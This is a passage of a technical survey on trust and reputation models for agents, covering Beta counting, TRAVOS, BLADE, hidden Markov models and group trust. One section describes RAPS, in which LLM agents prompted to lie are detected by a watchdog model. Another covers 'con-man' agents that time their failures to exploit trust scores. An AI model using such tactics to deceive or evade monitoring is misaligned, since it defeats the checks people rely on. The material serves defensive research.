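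The number of intervals is a matter of judgement. With five, a reporter that estimates an agent's rate at 0.79 when the true rate is 0.81 eventually counts as inaccurate, because the two values fall on opposite sides of a boundary. With wider intervals, fewer honest errors are counted as inaccurate, but so are fewer dishonest ones.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS against the Beta reputation system with its filter. Their simulated market had 20 reporters and 101 providers, whose success rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The client had no direct experience with the providers. In separate experiments, 100%, 50% or none of the reporters were accurate, and the rest either lied or added random noise. A lying reporter with an estimate of 0.9 reported 0.1. For each mix, the researchers ran 50 independent episodes and measured the average gap between the client's trust value and the provider's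 true success rate. A client that always answers 0.5 has an average gap of about 0.25 in this market.

When any reporters lied, TRAVOS's error was never higher than the filter's, and it fell as the client gained experience of the reporters. The filter does not learn from the past, so its error stayed flat. Both methods beat a constant guess of 0.5 when half the reporters lied, but did worse than that guess when all of them lied, though TRAVOS's error was smaller. The filter had a small advantage only when every reporter was noisy and the client had fewer than ten past interactions with each.

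In a further experiment, the client also had some direct experience. When half the reporters lied and the client had only ten past interactions with each, adding their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than using direct experience alone. The effect disappeared at 20 interactions. This is a problem for clients new to a market, which have the greatest need for reports but are least able to judge them.

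Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation with 90 buyers and six sellers over 60 days. When 30% of buyers lied, the filter was much better than TRAVOS at spotting liars for the first ten days, although TRAVOS did better over the whole period. TRAVOS also did poorly when sellers built up a good reputation and then turned dishonest, because truthful reports about their old behaviour then looked like lies. A "personalized" method, designed by two of the paper's three authors, performed best overall. It starts from how well a reporter agrees with the public and gives the client's own experience more weight as it accumulates. Its results dipped when 40% of buyers lied, because it still relied partly on public opinion.

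### How much one report should change a reporter's standing

A reporter that was wrong about an agent after a single job deserves less blame than one that was wrong after a hundred. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, provide a measure of certainty that can express this. If f(x) is the posterior density for the success rate, starting from a flat prior, then

certainty = ½ ∫ |f(x) − 1| dx,

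with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is the area by which the posterior rises above the flat line. It is 0 with no evidence and 0.25 after one failure. It also falls when the evidence conflicts: ten jobs give a certainty of 0.52 if eight succeeded, but 0.45 if five did.

Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, use certainty to update trust in a reporter. After dealing with the agent, the client gives the report an accuracy score q between 0 and 1, which is one minus the typical distance between the success rate the client observed and the rates the report makes plausible. The client multiplies q and 1 − q by the certainty of the report and by the certainty of its own observations, then adds the first result to the reporter's successes and the second to the reporter's failures.

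They reject one of their earlier scores because it rewards exaggeration. In their example, the client has seen two successes and one failure, and a reporter claims 1,000 of each. The earlier score gives this report more credit than a claim of five successes and five failures. Their preferred score does too, since by its formula the inflated report gets 0.83 and the modest one 0.78. The inflated report also carries more weight because it is more certain. Another score they considered penalizes the exaggeration, but it also penalizes a reporter that is confident and nearly right. The preferred score is reasonable for honest reporters whose estimates are slightly off, but a client that uses it needs some other limit on how many jobs a reporter can claim.

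### Learning what a reporter's words mean

Discounting a reporter's ratings wastes information when the reporter lies consistently. If a reporter always calls good work bad and bad work good, anyone who knows this can reverse its ratings and learn as much as they would from an honest reporter. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents a model called BLADE, designed to learn how a reporter's ratings relate to the actual quality of the work.

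BLADE is a Bayesian network with nodes for the properties of each seller that the buyer cares about, such as whether goods arrive on time. Arrows run from these nodes to each reporter's rating of the seller. Each reporter has its own table, which gives the probability of each rating for each combination of properties and applies to every seller it rates. The tables and the sellers' properties are unknown and have Dirichlet priors. The buyer learns a reporter's table from its ratings of sellers the buyer already knows, then uses the table to infer the properties of unfamiliar sellers from the reporter's ratings of them.

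Suppose the client has compared a reporter's ratings with its own for 20 past jobs. The reporter rated all ten successes "bad" and all ten failures "good". With a flat prior on each part of the table, the probability of a "good" rating is 1/12 after a success and 11/12 after a failure. The reporter now rates ten jobs by an analyst the client has never used, nine as "good" and one as "bad".

Take one "good" rating first. If the client starts by thinking that success and failure are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the job really succeeded:

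(0.5 × 1/12) / (0.5 × 1/12 + 0.5 × 11/12) = 1/12, or 0.08.

To use all ten ratings, the client calculates their likelihood for each possible reliability θ. A "good" rating has probability (11 − 10θ)/12 and a "bad" one (1 + 10θ)/12, so the likelihood of nine "good" ratings and one "bad" is proportional to (11 − 10θ)⁹(1 + 10θ). Averaging θ over the resulting posterior gives a trust value of 0.14.

| Method | Trust value for the new analyst |
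|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.83 |
| TRAVOS | 0.50 |
| BLADE | 0.14 |

Pooling treats the ratings as accurate. In TRAVOS, ρ is almost zero because this reporter's praise has always come before failures, so the client is left with the flat prior. Only BLADE leads the client to conclude that the analyst is probably bad, and it doesn't require an explanation of why the ratings are reversed. The reporter may be lying, or it may like long, speculative drafts that the client considers unacceptable.

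Regan and colleagues compared the three methods in a simulated market with 20 reporters, 11 sellers the buyer knew and 11 it did not. As the share of deceptive reporters rose from none to all, the errors of TRAVOS and the filtered Beta system increased, while BLADE's did not change. When they replaced the deceptive reporters with noisy ones, all three methods got worse because random ratings carry no information about the sellers.

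The deceptive reporters in this test reversed every rating, which is the easiest kind of lie for BLADE to learn. A cleverer reporter would be accurate about everyone except one seller it wanted to promote. Regan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect other reporters to outweigh the false ratings. That seems optimistic, because every rating adds one observation to BLADE's counts and nothing in the model limits how many ratings a reporter can submit. BLADE also needs enough shared experience to fill in a table for each reporter. Teacy and colleagues later reported that their hierarchical model, HABIT, was up to twice as accurate as BLADE.

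### Counting one observation several times

Reports can mislead a client even if every reporter is honest and accurate. Suppose one client hires an analyst once, is pleased with the draft and tells nine others, and all ten then report one success. With a flat prior, pooling these reports as ten separate successes gives a trust value of 11/12, or 0.92. Only one job took place, so the correct value is 2/3. The false confidence is worse than the error in the trust value. The chance that the analyst's reliability is below 0.6 is 36% after one success, but pooling the reports puts it at 0.4%.

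The Bayesian network for this situation has one arrow from the analyst's reliability to the outcome of the job, and ten arrows from that outcome to the reports. Someone who knew the outcome would learn nothing more about the analyst from the reports. Pooling uses a different network, in which each report is about a separate job.

None of the remedies above corrects this. The ten reports agree with each other, so an outlier filter keeps them. Each reporter has a good record, so TRAVOS hardly discounts their reports. BLADE can learn what each reporter's ratings mean, but it treats the ratings as independent once the seller's properties are known. Jøsang and Ismail require that the same feedback not be counted twice, and Wang and colleagues allow reports to be added only if the chains of agents that carried them do not overlap. The client has to check both conditions itself. It can ask reporters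 for first-hand outcomes only, each with a job number, and count each job once.

### When the client never sees an outcome

TRAVOS and BLADE both depend on outcomes the client observes itself. A client that commissions forecasts for 2040 will not see any outcomes for years. It can still judge a reporter by whether the reporter's claims fit what the client already believes, and people seem to do this. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this belief-based updating, as opposed to outcome-based updating.

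They study a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson. An agent has a probability P(h) for a hypothesis h, such as "this analyst is reliable". For each source it also has a distribution τ(x) over x, the probability that the source reports correctly. Write T for the mean of that distribution. When the source asserts h, the agent updates both:

P_new(h) = T·P(h) / [T·P(h) + (1 − T)(1 − P(h))]

τ_new(x) = τ(x) · [x·P(h) + (1 − x)(1 − P(h))] / [T·P(h) + (1 − T)(1 − P(h))]

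If the source denies h instead, P(h) and 1 − P(h) swap places in the formulas, and the first formula gives the probability that h is false. The agent comes to trust a source more if they agree about h and less if they disagree.

Repeating these two steps causes the problem. Suppose the client is 95% sure that the analyst is reliable, and a source with a mean trust of 0.67, from a Beta(2, 1) prior, reports three times that the analyst is not reliable.

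| | Belief that the analyst is reliable | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| After one denial | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| After two denials | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| After three denials | 0.92 | below 0.43 |

After two denials, the client believes the source is more often wrong than right, so the third denial makes it more confident in the analyst. Its only evidence against the source is that it disagreed with the source's reports. This inference would be sensible if the client could check the reports against outcomes, and BLADE does something similar. The order of the reports also matters, because the client judges later reports against beliefs shaped by earlier ones.

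In earlier simulations by the same researchers, agents worked in isolation. After ten pieces of evidence, those that updated their trust had beliefs about as inaccurate as those that kept it fixed, and those that updated did slightly worse when the sources were reliable. To study how beliefs develop in a group, von Sydow and colleagues then ran 100 simulations of 50 agents over 50 steps, with a hypothesis that was always true. Some agents talked to their neighbours in a network while others saw the same evidence without communicating, and some updated their trust while others kept it at 0.66.

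With evidence that was correct 66% of the time, the agents that both communicated and updated their trust had the most accurate average beliefs after about 20 steps. Agents that communicated with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the trust-updating groups split into two camps and stayed split, with each camp treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view. In others, the whole group settled on the wrong answer. With highly reliable evidence, the groups did not split, and updating trust got them to the truth faster. An isolated agent with fixed trust was slowest, but it would reach the truth eventually because no feedback loop could keep it at a wrong answer. The researchers disagreed about how to interpret the results. Updating trust for its early speed is probably worthwhile for a client only if the client must decide soon or has good reason to think its sources are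 reliable.

### RAPS: reputation among language-model agents

Much the same problem arises in programs built from several language models, where one agent often has to use another's answer with no outcome to check it against. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, a system with no central controller. Agents publish messages, and the system passes each message to agents whose stated roles match its content. Each agent also keeps its own reputation scores for the others and stops sending work to those that score badly.

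Each agent i keeps three initially flat Beta distributions about another agent j: one for its own checks of j's work, one for j's honesty as a reporter, and one for j's overall reputation. The overall reputation score is a probability of misbehaviour, so lower is better, unlike with a trust value.

- *First-hand checks.* When j publishes a message in response to i's work, a language model acting as i's "watchdog" judges it. The message scores 0 if it is useful and consistent with the context, and 1 if it contains a fault such as a factual error. Agent i multiplies its old counts by a forgetting factor of 0.9 and adds the new result.
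- *Testing testimony.* Agent i can ask other agents for their first-hand counts on j. It divides the gap between a reporter's mean and its own overall mean by √(V₁ + V₂), where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two distributions. If the result reaches a set threshold, the report fails.
- *Merging.* If a report passes, or if i already trusts the reporter, i multiplies the reported counts by a weight ω below one and adds them to its own.

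Suppose i's overall counts for j are 2 bad and 6 good, so the misbehaviour probability is 0.25. A reporter sends counts of 7 bad and 3 good, a probability of 0.7. The difference of 0.45 is 2.25 times the combined standard deviation, so i rejects the report if the threshold is 2. If the threshold is 3 and ω = 0.1, i accepts the report and adds 0.7 to its bad count and 0.3 to its good count, which raises the probability to 0.30.

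The test for testimony compares a report with the agent's own beliefs, so an agent whose early checks were wrong will tend to reject accurate reporters, as in the Olsson model. ω by itself also doesn't stop a flood of invented evidence, because a reporter can claim a million observations with a mean close enough to pass. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an honest agent's counts can never add up to more than 10, so an easy fix is for i to reject any report with a higher total.

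Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They made some agents lie by changing their instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the reputation layer.

| Truthful agents | Lying agents | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3 | 84.3 |
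| 2 | 3 | 33.3 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6 | 86.3 |

The layer makes little difference when all the agents are honest, since the 1.3-point difference amounts to two questions. It added less than one point on a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark without liars. With three liars among five agents, it raised accuracy by 50 points, while the best competing system got 32%. An outlier filter would probably have failed here because the liars were in the majority.

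The watchdog is probably responsible for most of this improvement. The experiments remove the reputation layer only as a whole, so they do not show whether testimony improved results beyond first-hand checks. The published pseudocode also updates reputations from first-hand checks alone. The attack consisted of misleading answers, and no experiment isolates the effect of false testimony about other agents.

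The watchdog ran on the same language model as the agents it checked. The liars were instructed to lie, so a watchdog with the same knowledge and no such instructions could often see that their answers were wrong. A single agent reasoning step by step on this model scored 83.0%, the same as RAPS with three liars, so the reputation layer restored the group to the accuracy the model already had alone. The model's own mistakes are harder to catch, because the watchdog is likely to share them and mark the wrong answers as good. Li and colleagues say that the system cannot make up for knowledge its underlying model lacks, and that it is vulnerable at the start, before the agents have checked enough of each other's work.

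Under the published settings, two bad messages in a row exclude a new agent. The first raises its misbehaviour probability from 0.50 to 0.68, and the second raises it to 0.77, above the cut-off of 0.7. The agent that excluded it then sends it no more work and so makes no new checks. A watchdog's early mistake can therefore be permanent unless reports from other agents correct it.

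## Tracking agents whose behaviour changes

The Beta count assumes an agent's behaviour is fixed, but suppliers update their software, sellers run short of money, and some agents build up a good record to abuse it later.

Suppose the client's analyst has written 20 acceptable drafts in a row, followed by two bad ones. The table gives the trust value for the next draft under three methods. The last column shows how many consecutive failures after the 20 successes would lower the trust value to 0.6 or below, the level at which the client from the first section stops hiring.

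| Method | Trust value after 20 successes and 2 failures | Failures in a row before the client stops |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting, flat prior | 0.875 | 13 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.74 | 5 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.35 | 2 |

### Forgetting old evidence

As in RAPS, the client multiplies its old counts by a forgetting factor r, a number below one, before it adds each new outcome. An outcome from i jobs ago therefore has a weight of rⁱ. With r = 0.9, the latest failure counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, and the 20 successes together as 7.1. The Beta formula then gives

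(7.1 + 1) / (7.1 + 1.9 + 2) = 0.74.

The order of the outcomes now matters. If the two failures had come first, plain counting would still give 0.875, but forgetting would give 0.89. (The client here keeps its flat prior at full weight. If it faded the prior too, 0.74 would become 0.78.)

The weights can never add up to more than 1/(1 − r), which is why RAPS has a limit of ten. A client with r = 0.9 therefore never becomes more certain than it would be after ten jobs, even if it has seen a thousand. This makes its estimates fluctuate even when the agent is stable. *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent with a fixed success rate of 0.8 and a record of eight successes and two failures. With r = 0.8, the trust value is anywhere from 0.57 to 0.80, depending on when the failures happened, whereas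 plain counting always gives 0.75.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, derived an exact formula for the error of forgetting when an agent's behaviour changes. Their example agent has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. After each job it stays in its current state with probability s, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. The error is the average squared difference between the trust value and the true probability that the next job will succeed, once the record is very long. For this agent, the formula gives the following errors.

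| Probability of staying (s) | No forgetting | r = 0.9 | Best r | Error at best r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.011 | no forgetting | 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.029 | about 0.2 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.109 | 0.060 | about 0.6 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.021 | about 0.87 | 0.021 |

When the agent changes state on most jobs, its long-run average predicts its next job better than its recent behaviour does. When changes are rarer, forgetting helps a great deal, but the best forgetting factor depends heavily on how rare they are. A client that used a factor of 0.9 would come close to the best possible result in the last row but fall well short of it in the two rows above.

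The client does not know s, and ElSalamouny and colleagues found no method in the literature for choosing r from the record. They quote Buchegger and Le Boudec's rule of thumb, r = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of jobs over which behaviour stays the same. At s = 0.99 the agent stays in a state for 100 jobs on average. Setting m = 100 gives r = 0.99 and an error of 0.080, about four times the minimum.

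Even a well-chosen forgetting factor may become unsuitable. Player and Griffiths (2020), in *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour*, point out that different agents change at different speeds, and that the same agent may change often for a while and then settle. They also argue that forgetting works for gradual changes but not sudden ones.

### Filtering with a hidden Markov model

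A hidden Markov model describes the changes explicitly. In the client's version, the analyst is in one of two states that the client cannot observe. It succeeds with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad state. It stays in the same state from one job to the next with probability 0.95.

Let g be the client's probability that the analyst is in the good state for the coming job. The trust value averages the two success rates:

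trust value = 0.9g + 0.2(1 − g).

The client then repeats two steps. The first, after each outcome, is to *correct* g by Bayes' rule:

- after a success, g becomes 0.9g / [0.9g + 0.2(1 − g)];
- after a failure, g becomes 0.1g / [0.1g + 0.8(1 − g)].

The second is to *predict* the state for the next job, allowing for a possible switch:

g becomes 0.95g + 0.05(1 − g).

If the client starts at g = 0.5, the filter runs as follows.

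| | g after correcting | g after predicting | Trust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 successes | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.86 |
| After the first failure | 0.649 | 0.634 | 0.64 |
| After the second failure | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.35 |

The first failure could easily be bad luck, since a good analyst fails one time in ten. Two failures in a row are much more likely to come from an analyst that has switched. Trust also recovers quickly, and a single success would bring its value back to 0.58. No run of successes, however long, raises the value above 0.86, because the analyst might switch before the next job.

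The figure of 0.35 depends on the assumed numbers. The same record would give 0.57 if the analyst stayed in its state with probability 0.99, or 0.69 if the bad state had a success rate of 0.6.

Plain counting gives the right answer if the analyst's reliability is fixed, because the two failures were then due to chance. The hidden Markov model is right if the analyst switches abruptly between two modes at about the assumed rates, as a program might when a service it depends on goes down. Forgetting is a reasonable approximation when reliability drifts slowly and the client knows too little about the drift to model it.

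The record is only limited evidence for choosing between them. Plain counting with a flat prior gives this exact sequence of outcomes a probability of 0.00019, and the hidden Markov model gives it 0.0012. A client that initially considered the two models equally plausible should now favour the hidden Markov model by about 6.5 to 1. Averaging their predictions with those weights gives a trust value of 0.42. But plain counting does poorly here largely because a flat prior gives very low success rates as much weight as high ones. An analyst with a fixed success rate of 0.9 would also produce this sequence with probability 0.0012, so a client already confident of such a rate would have no reason to prefer either the fixed-rate model or the hidden Markov model.

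### Learning the model from the record

In practice the client has to estimate the success rates and switching probabilities. The usual method is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it.

1. Using the current guess, the client calculates the probability that the agent was in each state at each past job. A forward pass through the record, which is the filter above, uses the outcomes up to that job, and a backward pass adds the later ones.
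2. It re-estimates each state's success rate as the expected number of successes in that state divided by the expected number of jobs in it. It re-estimates each switching probability as the expected number of such switches divided by the expected number of times the agent could have made one.
3. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

No round can lower the probability of the observed record. In *HMM-based Trust Model*, ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen prove that maximising this probability also minimises the model's expected prediction error if the record is long enough. This may not hold for short records, as the analyst's 22 jobs show.

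If the client's first guess makes the two states identical, with even odds of starting in either, the algorithm cannot separate them. Both end up with a success rate of 20/22, and the trust value is 0.91. From a different first guess, the algorithm can stop at a second model, in which the analyst always succeeds in the good state and always fails in the bad one. In this model, the analyst entered the bad state after job 20 and can never leave it, so the trust value is exactly 0. The record is about 15 times as probable under the second model as under the first, so a client that tried several first guesses and kept the best fit would have no trust in an analyst with 20 successes in 22 jobs. Adding one imaginary observation to every count, as with the Beta prior, raises the second model's trust value to about 0.48.

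Running Baum-Welch from several starting points is still sensible, because the algorithm finds only a local optimum, a model that small adjustments cannot improve. But extra starting points don't make up for a lack of data. An analyst that stays in its state with probability 0.95 switches about once in 20 jobs, so a hundred jobs contain only about five switches to learn from.

ElSalamouny (2011), in *Probabilistic trust models in network security*, tested how the length of the trustee's record affects the accuracy of the Beta and hidden Markov models. The trustee was the four-state agent described above, with s = 0.9. A truster and one honest reporter each took part in a fifth of its jobs and combined their evidence. The Beta model was more accurate than the hidden Markov model when the trustee had done few jobs, and less accurate when it had done many. ElSalamouny recommends starting with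 the Beta model and switching to the hidden Markov model once the record is long enough, but leaves the truster to decide when that is.

A truster that commissions only some of an agent's jobs also has a different switching probability to learn. If the analyst stays in its state with probability 0.95 from one job to the next, but the client commissions only a fifth of its jobs at random, the analyst has more chances to switch between the client's jobs. By ElSalamouny's formula, the probability that the client finds it in the same state next time is only 0.82. The client's trust value could then never rise above 0.75. Clients that deal with the analyst at different rates therefore see different switching probabilities and should not pool their evidence as if these were the same. Moe, Helvik and Knapskog's *Comparison of the Beta and the Hidden Markov Models of Trust* addresses a related problem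 with a model that accounts for the time between observations.

Pooling can also mix up the states. State labels are arbitrary, so one client's "state 1" may be the good state and another's the bad one. This doesn't affect either client's own trust value, because the calculation sums over both states. But if the two clients average their estimates label by label, success rates of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.55 for both states, and the model can no longer detect a change. The clients can avoid this by sorting their states by success rate before averaging.

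The client must also decide how many states to use. A model with too few blends distinct kinds of behaviour, while one with too many has more parameters than the record can support. If each outcome is either a success or a failure, two states require 5 parameters, three require 11 and four require 19. ElSalamouny reviews criteria for choosing the number of states, such as the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. Vogiatzis, MacGillivray and Chli (2010), in *A Probabilistic Model for Trust and Reputation*, instead make the success probability itself the hidden state, so the modeller does not have to pick a few fixed rates.

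### How the methods compare in tests

ElSalamouny and colleagues compared the hidden Markov model against forgetting on the same four-state agent. They deliberately gave the model only two states, so it could not match the agent exactly. For each value of s, they generated 10,000 sequences of 300 outcomes. They measured each method's error as the relative entropy between its prediction and the true probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge.

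When s was below 0.5, the hidden Markov model had a lower error than the other method at every forgetting factor, except at s = 0.25, where the agent picks its state afresh for every job and both methods had almost no error. When s was between 0.6 and 0.9, the hidden Markov model still had the lower error at most forgetting factors, but the other method did slightly better within a narrow range of them.

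There is little room for improvement with frequently changing agents, so the results for them are less impressive than they seem. At s = 0.4, ignoring the changes gives a squared error of only 0.006. The changes cause much larger errors when s is high, and there the best forgetting factor is more accurate than the hidden Markov model. But the researchers could find that factor only because they knew how the agent worked. A real client would have to guess it, and most guesses would do worse than the hidden Markov model. That model probably also benefited from being tested on an agent that was itself a hidden Markov model.

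Parhizkar and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the truster had to choose which of ten trustees to hire. Between 20% and 80% of the trustees changed their behaviour. Each changing trustee had a good success rate between 0.7 and 0.9 and a bad one between 0.1 and 0.3. After 100 practice interactions with randomly chosen trustees, the truster always picked the trustee with the highest trust value until it had 500 successes. The table shows the percentage of interactions that failed when 80% of trustees changed, averaged over 100 runs.

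| Behaviour of the changing trustees | Plain counting | Forgetting (r = 0.8) | Hidden Markov model | Change detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 38.3 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| The best trustees turn bad | 61.5 | 60.0 | 60.3 | 58.8 |
| Good, then bad, then good again | 23.2 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| Alternating at regular intervals | 31.8 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| Good or bad at random each time | 30.6 | 32.7 | 31.8 | 30.6 |

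The hidden Markov model did worse than simple forgetting on every behaviour except the random one. This contradicts earlier claims for such models, but the model had very little data to learn from. There were 100 practice interactions, about ten per trustee, and afterwards the truster learned only about the trustees it hired. Parhizkar and colleagues note that an influential earlier comparison involved a single trustee, so the truster never missed evidence by hiring someone else.

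The last column is their own method, which combines plain counting with a Page-Hinkley test, a standard way to detect a drop in an average. After each outcome, the truster subtracts the trustee's average so far from that outcome, adds a tolerance of 0.05, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls more than 12 below its highest point, the truster stops using that trustee. The method had significantly fewer failures than forgetting in 13 of the 20 combinations of behaviour and share of changing trustees, and significantly more in one. It had significantly fewer failures than the hidden Markov model in ten combinations, with no significant difference in the other ten.

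The test is slow on a short record. After 20 straight successes, it would need 19 straight failures to trigger, and by then the plain count would already have fallen to 0.51. The test has the advantage on long records. After 200 straight successes, 14 failures are enough to trigger it, whereas the plain count would need 134 to fall below 0.6. The truster goes back to a trustee it has dropped only if it has dropped all of them, which helps to explain the weaker result when bad trustees became good again.

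RaPTaR, a method by Player and Griffiths, also uses change detection. It compares older and newer outcomes with a statistical test and discards the older ones if the two sets differ too much. It also learns which behaviour tends to follow which, and how long each lasts, to anticipate the next change. Player and Griffiths pool the outcomes of agents that behave alike, and they report clear gains over forgetting when changes alter which agents are best. In the tests by Parhizkar and colleagues, where every trustee had its own record, RaPTaR had significantly more failures than the Page-Hinkley method in 18 of the 20 combinations.

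### Using the circumstances of each job

All these methods react only after at least one failure. A client might do better if it considered the job as well as the agent's past record. Liu and Datta (2012), in *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model*, give the example of a seller that is honest about cheap items and then cheats on an expensive one. The price is visible before the sale, so it can serve as a warning.

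Their model reverses the usual hidden Markov model by treating the outcomes, success and failure, as the states and features of the transaction as the observations. The truster can easily learn the switching probabilities by counting, because it knows how past transactions turned out. To predict the next outcome, it combines the probability that each outcome follows the last one with the probability of seeing the next transaction's features given that outcome.

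Suppose that 95% of the analyst's successes have led to another success, and that its last job succeeded. The next job is unusually expensive. Expensive jobs make up 10% of the analyst's past successes and 60% of its past failures. The trust value is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.76,

down from 0.95, before anything has gone wrong. (Liu and Datta's published formula sums over every possible sequence of past outcomes. A truster that knows the last outcome can skip that and use this single step.)

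A test of the contextual model used data from the Polish auction site Allegro on 150 sellers with more than 100 past transactions each. The features included how far the price was from the average for its category, how many items the seller had already sold, and the seller's reputation at the time. The truster learned from at least the first half of each seller's history and predicted the outcomes of later transactions. The contextual model missed fewer bad transactions and raised fewer false alarms than a hidden Markov model that used outcomes alone.

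Liu and Datta then built artificial sellers out of real transactions. One kind cheated after every 8 to 12 honest sales, another turned dishonest halfway through, and a third was honest at random about 70% of the time. The contextual model was more accurate on all three. Both models missed the first several bad sales after the halfway switch, though the contextual one adapted sooner. Liu and Datta left forgetting out of the comparison because they took an earlier study to have shown that hidden Markov models were better. Given the 2022 results, that was a significant omission.

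### Agents that exploit the model

A seller that cheats once every ten sales may be doing so on purpose. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White study what they call a con-man agent. It cooperates until its trust value reaches a threshold T, fails once, and then cooperates until the value returns to T.

If a trust model simply counts successes and failures, the con-man needs T/(1 − T) successes to make up for each failure, given a trust threshold of T. For a threshold of 0.8 that is four, however many times the agent has done this before. Salehi-Abari and White prove a similar result for FIRE, a trust model that gives more weight to recent ratings. In FIRE, too, the number of successes needed to make up for a failure never increases.

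Four successes for every failure is a success rate of 80%, so the plain count of 0.8 is correct as an average. If all jobs have the same stakes, the client still profits, because with the figures from the first section, four good drafts bring in 320 and the bad one loses 120. The con-man profits when jobs of very different value share one record. Suppose the client occasionally commissions a major report with ten times the usual stakes, a gain of 800 or a loss of 1,200. The break-even trust value is still 0.6, so a client with a trust value of 0.8 hires the analyst. If the analyst does four small jobs well and then fails on a major one, the client loses 880 per cycle.

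More responsive methods are not necessarily harder to exploit. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a flat prior, the con-man needs five successes per failure to get back to 0.8. With the client's hidden Markov model, the con-man needs only two, provided the client keeps hiring it. That model lowers trust sharply after a failure, but a couple of successes also greatly raise the probability that the analyst has returned to the good state. The Page-Hinkley test would not detect the con-man, because a steady cycle of four successes and one failure never lowers the average.

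Salehi-Abari and White propose a scheme, AER, that makes each failure harder to recover from than the last. Trust runs from −1 to 1. Each success closes a fraction α of the gap between the current trust value and 1, and each failure lowers trust by an amount that depends on a penalty β. After every failure, the scheme permanently reduces α and increases the size of the penalty. If α starts at 0.1, β starts at −0.2, and the penalty's growth rate is 0.1, a con-man needs 4 successes to recover from its first failure, and 8, 15, 30 and 66 to recover from the next four. It can still exploit a client a few times, but regaining trust in order to fail again soon stops being worthwhile, unless the agent can come back under a new name.

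However, AER penalizes honest agents heavily. An analyst that succeeds nine times in ten averages nine successes between failures. With these settings, it would need 15 successes to recover from its third failure, so its trust value would keep falling even though its work had not changed. The score is also no longer a probability, so the client could not use it to weigh gains against losses. AER makes the most sense where failures are nearly always deliberate.

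A better hidden Markov model would not solve the problem either, because its switching probabilities are fixed. ElSalamouny assumes that the probabilities of moving from one state to another never change and depend only on the current state. In the client's model, a good analyst turns bad with probability 0.05 whether the client's trust value is 0.5 or 0.85. But the con-man turns bad with probability 0 while its trust value is below the threshold and with probability 1 once it gets there. The trust value the model outputs causes the switch, and the graph has no arrow from that value to the analyst's state.

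Retraining does not add the missing arrow. A client that retrains on a long series of cycles may learn that a failure usually follows two successes, but a con-man that knows the method can calculate the new trust values as well as the client can, and will change its timing to suit. To represent this, the client would have to make the switching probabilities depend on its trust value and on what is at stake in the job. It could learn those probabilities only by giving the analyst valuable work while trust was high, and it would lose heavily on that work if the analyst were a con-man.

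## Estimating trust in a group as a unit

The client in the running example buys reports from a team, so it needs one trust value for the retriever, the analyst and the checker together. That value could mean at least three things: the reliability of the average member, the probability that the members' joint result is acceptable, or the success rate of past jobs under the team's name. These can differ widely for the same team.

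### The average, the joint result and the record

*Group Trust and Group Reputation* (Tong and Zhang, 2009) presented one of the first models of group trust. According to *Trust Management for Complex Agent Groups* (Nguyen, 2017), the model averages the reputations of a group's members. This is easy to calculate because any method for rating individuals supplies the inputs. Tong and Zhang reported that their model made smaller errors than TRAVOS when information was inaccurate, but TRAVOS rates individual agents, so the comparison is little evidence that averaging works for groups.

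The average of the members' trust values is the right value for the group if one member, picked at random, will do the job alone, as when a call centre passes a customer to whoever is free. The client's jobs need several members, so the chance of success depends on how their results combine. Suppose each member succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the report is acceptable only when all three succeed, the group's trust value is 0.9³, or 0.73. If all three instead answer the same question and the client takes the majority answer, only two need to succeed, and the value is 0.97. In the client's own team, a good checker can repair a bad draft, so neither rule fits exactly. If success requires the retriever and at least one of the analyst and the checker, the value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), or 0.89.

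In the first section, a client that gains 80 from a good job and loses 320 from a bad one broke even at a trust value of 0.8. If it relied on the average of 0.9, it would hire a team whose members must all succeed, and it would lose about 28 per job.

The third meaning does not require choosing a rule. The client grades only finished reports and applies the Beta count to the team as if it were one agent, so the results already reflect how the members help or hinder each other. The record is harder to interpret when the members change. Suppose the team succeeded on 36 of 40 jobs with its original analyst and on 5 of 10 with a replacement. With a flat prior, the full record gives a trust value of 0.81, while the jobs by the current members give 0.50. The full record is the better guide if the team's quality comes mainly from something that stays when members leave, such as its procedures. If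 the quality comes from the analyst, the client should count only the jobs by the current members. But in a market with ten retrievers, ten analysts and ten checkers, most of the 1,000 possible teams will have no record.

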